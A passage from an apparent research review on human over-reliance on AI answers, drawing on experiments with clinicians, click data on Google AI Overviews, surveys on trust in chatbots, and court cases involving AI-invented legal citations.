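Deferring to CORA was therefore the better choice on average, even for specialists. But always deferring would have meant abandoning all 48 of the right answers that physicians could have defended. To do better than CORA, a physician would need to be more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones, and insist only when her confidence is high. A general feeling of competence would make her insist on right and wrong answers alike. The physicians stayed wrong in 61 of the 171 decisions in which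 CORA could have corrected them. Some of them may have been too sure of their first answer, but Chanda and colleagues did not record their confidence.

Researchers seldom study directly whether knowing a subject helps people notice AI errors. Of the eighteen studies in the table by Blanchard and colleagues, only one, by He and colleagues, relates people's reliance on wrong AI answers to how expert they believe they are. Recording confidence before people see the AI's advice would be useful, since experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues found that access to AI can raise people's confidence.

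### Familiar advice, short time and unfamiliar subjects

Experts can miss a system's errors when it has built up a record of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

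| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made hardly any difference when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still misread more than half of the mammograms. Every radiologist had the image on the screen, so they could check the suggestion without looking anything up.

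The ten correct suggestions at the start may have contributed. After ten successes, someone with no prior idea of the system's accuracy could reasonably estimate that the next suggestion had about a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong (Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to the record). The actual error rate over the next 40 was 30%. The researchers did not include a group that saw errors from the beginning, so we can't tell how much of the deference came from this early record. The suggestions were ratings of images, and a chatbot's reasoned paragraph may persuade people more or less.

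Time pressure should affect the two benefits of expertise differently. A doctor who remembers the right dose can notice a wrong one immediately, but even a quick check takes time, and a doctor in a hurry may skip it. Working out which answer is right also takes time, as Shaw and Nave's experiment with a 30-second limit on puzzles showed. The trials by Qazi, Goh and Chanda and their colleagues did not compare doctors under different time limits. Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient and could consult other references, but the planted errors still lowered their scores.

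Knowledge of a narrow field may also do little to help people notice errors just outside it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. The second finding is what one would expect if expertise helps partly by making answers easier to check. A dermatologist who asks a chatbot about a heart drug would still know how to find a reliable guideline, but she probably wouldn't remember the right dose, so she would have to decide to check the answer without noticing anything wrong with it.

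## Evidence from real use: clicks, surveys and court cases

In experiments, researchers can plant an error and watch what people do with it. In ordinary use, nobody marks the wrong answers, so evidence of missed errors has to come from indirect sources, such as the pages people open, their survey answers and court rulings issued after someone exposes a mistake.

### Clicks after an AI Overview

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 American adults who let Pew track their browsing. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and about 18% of these produced an AI summary. The table shows what people did after they reached a results page, with the remainder in the last row.

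| Next action | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to another site | About 65% | About 69% |

People opened a cited source on only about 1% of search pages with an AI summary. The true figure may be a little higher, because Pew Research Center recorded at most three sources per summary and would have missed clicks on any others. Pew had only the addresses of the pages people visited, so it reran every search in April to see whether a summary appeared.

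The drop from 15% to 8% is harder to interpret because the two figures come from different searches. Summaries appeared for 60% of the searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "when". Someone who only wants a date may have little reason to open a page, whether or not Google shows a summary.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, removed this difficulty by hiding Overviews from people chosen at random. In January 2026 they used Prolific to recruit 1,065 Americans who searched with Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each person installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks for up to two weeks. For 396 people, Google looked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

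| | Overviews visible | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that triggered an Overview: clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches that triggered an Overview: share with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Other searches: clicks to other websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other searches: share with no such click | 50% | 47% |

When an Overview appeared, it cut clicks to other websites by about 38%. The Overviews probably caused this drop, rather than some difference between the groups, because the two groups behaved almost alike on other searches, where the extension changed nothing. The kind of question seems to explain little of the drop. With Overviews hidden, the searches that would have triggered one drew 0.61 clicks, nearly as many as the 0.66 on other searches.

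Clicks fell only when the Overview appeared at the top of the page, which it did in more than 80% of cases. They also fell more among people who were comfortable with AI tools. When Overviews were visible, this group opened about 0.14 fewer pages per search than everyone else, and when Overviews were hidden, it opened almost the same number. People who trusted AI-generated information showed a similar but weaker pattern, which could be due to chance.

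Agarwal and Sen call their April 2026 draft preliminary. They plan to also analyze the types of search and how long people spend on the pages they open, which would help tell a quick glance from a careful reading. The participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers, and people may behave differently on phones.

The results for AI Mode are weaker evidence, because many people in that group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. People in the group made 0.36 clicks per conversation, compared with 0.52 per search for those who used Google as usual, and 70% of conversations led to no click. The true gap may be larger, since one conversation can contain several searches. Those who stayed in the group presumably disliked AI Mode least, but even they rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 3 out of 5, compared with about 4 in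 the other groups.

The number of errors people accept also depends on how many Overviews they see, which is uncertain. Overviews appeared for about 42% of the searches in this experiment. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and found that the share showing Overviews in the US rose from 42% to 67%. Xu and colleagues found only 13.7% for trending searches. The figure depends heavily on which searches researchers choose.

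### What a missing click can show

A reader who doesn't click a cited source may still have checked the answer. She may have compared it with the descriptions of other pages below the Overview, searched again in different words, asked a colleague, or already known the answer. In Pew Research Center's browsing records, a second search that tests the summary falls into the same 65% as a switch to an unrelated website.

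Some of the clicks that Overviews remove would have been a reader's first look at an answer, not a check on one. Without an Overview, someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg usually has to open a page to find out, and it may be the only page she reads. Overviews removed about 0.23 clicks per search, and an unknown share of these were first looks. Readers who lose a first look still miss the clues that the page itself would have given them.

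A missing click also doesn't show that the answer was wrong or that the reader believed it. Suppose 1,000 searches produce an Overview and 90 of them are wrong, the rate Oumi measured in February 2026. If people open a cited source 1% of the time whether or not the answer is right, only about one of the 90 people shown a wrong Overview will open a source. The other 89 may have believed the Overview, known better, scrolled past it or checked it somewhere else. The click records would be the same whether the over-reliance rate was close to zero or close to 99%.

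A click is weak evidence that someone checked an answer. People also open pages to buy tickets or read more, and the audit by Agnoli and colleagues found that a cited page may not bear on the claim.

Neither Pew Research Center nor Agarwal and Sen compared clicks on right and wrong answers in ordinary searches. Researchers could learn more by grading the answers people saw and making that comparison, as Yazan and colleagues did in their experiment.

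### What people say about AI answers

After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen also asked participants whether they had noticed any change in Google Search. More than 95% of each group said no or were unsure, even though one group had lost Overviews from about four in ten searches. The two groups gave the same ratings for satisfaction, quality and ease. Surveys about AI answers depend on people noticing and remembering how they use them, but these participants overlooked a large change to a page they used several times a day.

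In February 2026, 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, 30% said they did not, and 10% were not sure whether they did, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026).

Interviews can show people's reasons, which click records can't. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes two interview studies of people who get news from AI. In a Northwestern University study, all 20 participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher. "They know the answers they are getting are not perfect," said Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, but most found the convenience worth it. Participants used chatbots for an overview of a subject and turned to established outlets for deeper research and high-stakes stories.

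In the other study, by the Center for News, Technology, and Innovation, 53 people gave similar reasons for liking chatbots, such as being able to tailor information to their interests. They saw chatbots as a supplement to journalism. Both groups were small, so the results can't show how common these views are.

The Northwestern participants also said they scanned the list of citations for names such as the New York Times or CNN and often did not click. One called this "a transitive property", meaning that trust in CNN carried over to an answer that cited it. This reasoning fails if the answer misstates the CNN article, and readers who don't open the link won't find out. Aral and colleagues report that in their earlier experiment, reference links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented.

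People also use chatbots for health information despite doubts about its accuracy. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, surveyed 5,111 American adults in October 2025. Of those who ever got health information from chatbots, 48% called it highly convenient, but only 18% called it highly accurate. Another 58% called it somewhat accurate, and 23% called it not too accurate or not accurate at all. Among people who got health information from doctors and other health care providers, 65% called it highly accurate.

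*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes by June 2026, based on a survey of 3,488 people. A quarter used them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and 48% found it somewhat helpful. These ratings don't measure accuracy, since a patient whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured about a headache may find the reply very helpful until she becomes seriously ill.

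Half of the adults in the October survey said it was at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information was accurate, and 54% said they had at least some difficulty knowing what to trust when information conflicted. An AI answer that leaves out the conflict may make this feel easier without helping people decide what to trust.

### How people say they recognise errors

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey that covered errors more directly. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, answered questions about ChatGPT. The percentages below cover the 187 who had used such tools.

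Most respondents (82%) had heard of hallucinations. 68% said they had encountered one, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. Of those who had, 58% said they noticed the error because the content was poor, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Typical comments were that the answers contradicted common sense, were inconsistent or were "simply wrong". Readers can notice such errors from the text or from what they already know, but respondents could not have reported plausible errors that they still believed.

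About 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's answers, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. One participant described a rule close to the earlier calculation of when a check is worth the time. They were more likely to check when an error would do more damage, when they could not judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when the answer seemed illogical. Others checked only when an answer looked strange, so they would catch implausible errors but miss the plausible ones that cause over-reliance.

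These figures probably overstate how often people check AI answers. Some participants in Ryser and colleagues' study said they always verified ChatGPT's output but also admitted to relying uncritically on its summaries, perhaps because they didn't think of a summary as an answer that needs checking. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the sample probably included many people interested in the subject. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

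The survey probably also lowered the trust in AI that it was measuring, at least for some participants. It showed them an example of a hallucination, and some seem to have learned from it that such errors existed. One of these said the example made every earlier AI answer feel doubtful. Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, now wondered whether to stop using it.

### Why self-reports miss errors

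Survey answers, like the students' complaints about hallucinations, leave out every error that people neither doubted nor checked. As one participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

The people who over-rely most may report the fewest errors in surveys, because they can report only the errors they notice. Suppose two users each read 200 answers from the same chatbot, 18 of them wrong. One notices 12 of the errors and the other notices 2, and both accept whatever they don't notice. Their over-reliance rates are 33% and 89%. In a survey, the second user would say that the chatbot is hardly ever wrong, that she trusts it and that she sees little need to check. A researcher with only the survey might conclude that she had a better chatbot or had learned to use it well.

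In a survey by Pasquini and colleagues, 45% of people who often got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who did so sometimes or rarely. Frequent users may ask questions that chatbots answer well, or they may miss more errors. People who caught a serious error may also have stopped using chatbots often, leaving the more satisfied users in the frequent group. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because nobody compared the answers people received with medical evidence.

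Surveys are still the best evidence on some questions, such as whether a reader trusts an answer because it cites CNN, or whether she considers a news summary good enough for a casual question. Clicks don't show either of these. Surveys and interviews are also useful for learning what people intend to do about errors, but they are much weaker evidence of which errors people actually catch.

### Invented cases in court filings

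Errors in legal documents leave a public record, because lawyers have to name the cases they cite and opponents can look them up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list called *AI Hallucination Cases* of court decisions in which somebody relied on content that AI had invented, usually citations. On 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

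The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In June 2023 a federal court in New York fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a document that relied on case law invented by ChatGPT. The database lists ten fabrications. One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. The airline's lawyers looked for the cases and could not find them.

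Charlotin's later entries show that publicity about such cases has not ended the problem. In November 2025 a lawyer cited a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act" before a Canadian tribunal, which found that no such law existed. That month, a lawyer's filing to the UK's Upper Tribunal contained one invented case and misrepresented four real ones. Charlotin lists the outcome as a referral to the bar, the lawyer's professional body.

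The British case also illustrates why the database probably captures invented citations much better than subtler errors, which may be more common. An opponent can expose an invented case with one search, but to show that a real case was misrepresented, she has to read the judgment and argue about what it means, and the lawyer who cited it can reply that the reading is defensible.

Specialised tools don't remove the risk. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts have treated false citations as a failure of professional verification and have not accepted the tool's error as an excuse. A lawyer who pays for a professional product may still reasonably expect it to have checked its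 answers.

These cases show that lawyers can miss AI errors even though they are trained to look up citations and their careers are at stake. This is consistent with the NASA experiment, in which only one of ten experts set out to check the references, though they knew how.

### A customer and an airline's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, an ordinary customer relied on a wrong answer from the chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused the refund. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay compensation.

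The Air Canada chatbot's reply included a link to a page with the correct policy. The airline pointed out that the correct information was on its website and argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for misleading information on its own site. A customer who sees the airline's name above the chat window has little reason to check the chatbot's answer against other pages on the site.

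The error came to light because the chatbot promised too much and the airline refused to pay when Moffatt claimed the money. Had the chatbot wrongly said that no reduced fare existed, the customer would probably have paid the full price and never learned of the mistake. A collection of disputes will therefore over-represent errors that cost the company money, because errors in its favour can go unnoticed.

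### Why the cases give no rate

Court records can't show how often lawyers miss AI errors, because they leave out false citations that no opponent or judge looked up and those that lawyers deleted before filing. If courts had exposed one in ten of the false citations in filings, 2,184 decisions would represent about 22,000 affected filings. If they had exposed one in a hundred, the figure would be about 218,000. Calculating the rate would also require knowing how many errors lawyers removed.

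An early version of the database, copied in 2025 by beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 121 cases, with a note that it did not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. Such counts can miss cases that have no written opinion yet. For that reason, an analysis published by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, left out a hearing at which a lawyer faced questions about hallucinations in a filing. The database also includes people who represented themselves, so the total is not a count of lawyers. For some entries, including the British one, it lists the use of AI only as "implied".

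The growth of the list is just as hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. By 14 May 2026 there were 1,434, according to Blanchard and colleagues. The list grew by about five decisions a day between December and May, and at about the same pace between May and October. Lawyers may be using AI more and checking it better, or opponents may have become quicker to look up citations. Courts also take time to rule, and Charlotin may find decisions late. The rate of missed errors could therefore be rising, falling or constant.

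### Where real use and the laboratory agree

The records and the experiments have different weaknesses, so findings that appear in both deserve more confidence.

The best-supported finding is that people seldom open the sources an AI answer cites. In Pew Research Center's records, they did so on about 1% of the pages with a summary. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened a link in about a quarter of the cases where they could. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's links accounted for about 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened. These percentages have different denominators and can't be averaged. The highest comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which people could not search for themselves and had little to do but judge the answer.

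Satisfaction is also a poor guide to how people reached an answer. Hiding Overviews changed how many pages people opened but not their ratings. Ratings in the SUV experiment did not reflect the wrong figure either.

People who doubt AI answers in general often don't check them. The Northwestern participants knew that the answers were imperfect but still accepted them for most purposes. Greater scepticism had a similarly limited effect in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues. Accepting a possibly wrong answer to a casual question can be sensible, though, and interviews don't show how often this went badly.

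Survey answers and recorded behavior agree less on how many people check. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always verified answers and 11% said they never did. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where software recorded the pages people visited, 41% opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 32% for none. The shares who always checked are close, but the share who did no checking on the web was about three times the share who said they never checked. The two groups had different tasks, and some participants in the experiment may have known an answer or asked another AI tool. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect if people overstate how much they check.

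### Why laboratory rates do not carry over

The acceptance rates in the experiments range from about 20% to 100%, and each applies only to the conditions it was measured under. Ordinary use differs in several ways, some of which would lower the rate and others raise it.

| Condition | In many experiments | In ordinary use | Laboratory rate is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong | Often half, and nearly all on the film questions | About one in ten in Oumi's test | Too low, if frequent errors make people warier |
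| Purpose | Judging answers, sometimes with errors expected | Getting something done | Too low |
| Questions | Ones that few people can answer | Also ones about a person's own job, town or family | Too high |
| Ways to check | Limited time and often no outside sources | Any source, at any time | Too high |
| Stakes | A few cents or dollars | From idle curiosity to a medical decision | Either |
| Choice of tool | Everyone sees the answer, or can request it | People decide when AI is worth asking | Either |

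Of the differences in the table, purpose is the hardest for laboratories to correct. A participant who reads an answer in order to rate it has already begun to evaluate it, whereas Moffatt wanted a cheaper ticket. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that few studies directly examine how people respond to hallucinations from an organisation's own chatbot, so research on similar tasks has to stand in for them.

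The choice of tool also affects whose behaviour a rate describes, which is why Shaw and Nave's first study gave rates of both 80% and 42%. A person at home can ask AI about films and call a doctor about a drug. If she chooses well, she will rely on AI mostly where errors are rare or harmless, and a rate from an experiment that assigned her the questions will overstate the harm. If she asks AI about the things she knows least, the rate may understate the harm.

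The estimated number of accepted errors depends heavily on which laboratory rate is used. Among 1,000 Overviews with 90 errors, readers would accept 72 of the errors at the 80% rate from Shaw and Nave's first study. They would accept about 32 at the 35% rate that Yazan and colleagues estimated for people with free use of the web, and about 17 at the 19% rate from Irons and colleagues' participants, who had the relevant paragraphs beside the answer. To choose the right rate for ordinary searches, a researcher would need to know how often readers know the answer, look elsewhere or stop at the first sentence.
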